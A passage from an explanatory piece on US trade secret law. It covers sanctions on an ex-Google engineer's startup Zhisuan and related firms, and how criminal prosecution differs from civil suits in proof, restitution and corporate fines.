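The government also sanctioned Ding's startup, Zhisuan, without prosecuting it. The State Department's October 19 sanctions also covered MiraclePlus, a startup program that had given Zhisuan seed money for an ownership stake, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures", the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions came under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), and did not require the government to convict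 the companies.

### How a prosecution differs from a civil suit

Prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit. They must also prove what the defendant knew and intended. A laboratory that merely had reason to know a recruit's method was stolen could owe damages under the DTSA, but that would not be enough to convict it of theft.

Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone used the secret. Copying it with the required intent is a crime, and so is attempting to. This made Ding's case much better suited to a prosecution than to a suit for damages. A civil plaintiff can also sue over acquisition alone, but if the engineer built nothing and the owner lost no sales, the court would have little loss or gain to measure.

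Restitution is also narrower than damages because it covers the victim's losses from the crime but not exemplary damages. A convicted company can be fined much more than an individual. The maximum is $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater, including the research costs it avoided. If a jury convicted Lab B, its $120 million in avoided costs alone would allow a fine of $360 million, which would go to the government rather than to Lab A.

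In a criminal case, the owner can report the theft and cooperate, as Google says it did, but prosecutors decide what to charge and whether to accept a plea. Federal law also allows the Attorney General to ask a civil court for an injunction against trade secret theft. A criminal investigation can hinder the owner's lawsuit, because an engineer who fears prosecution may refuse to answer questions, as Levandowski and Li did.
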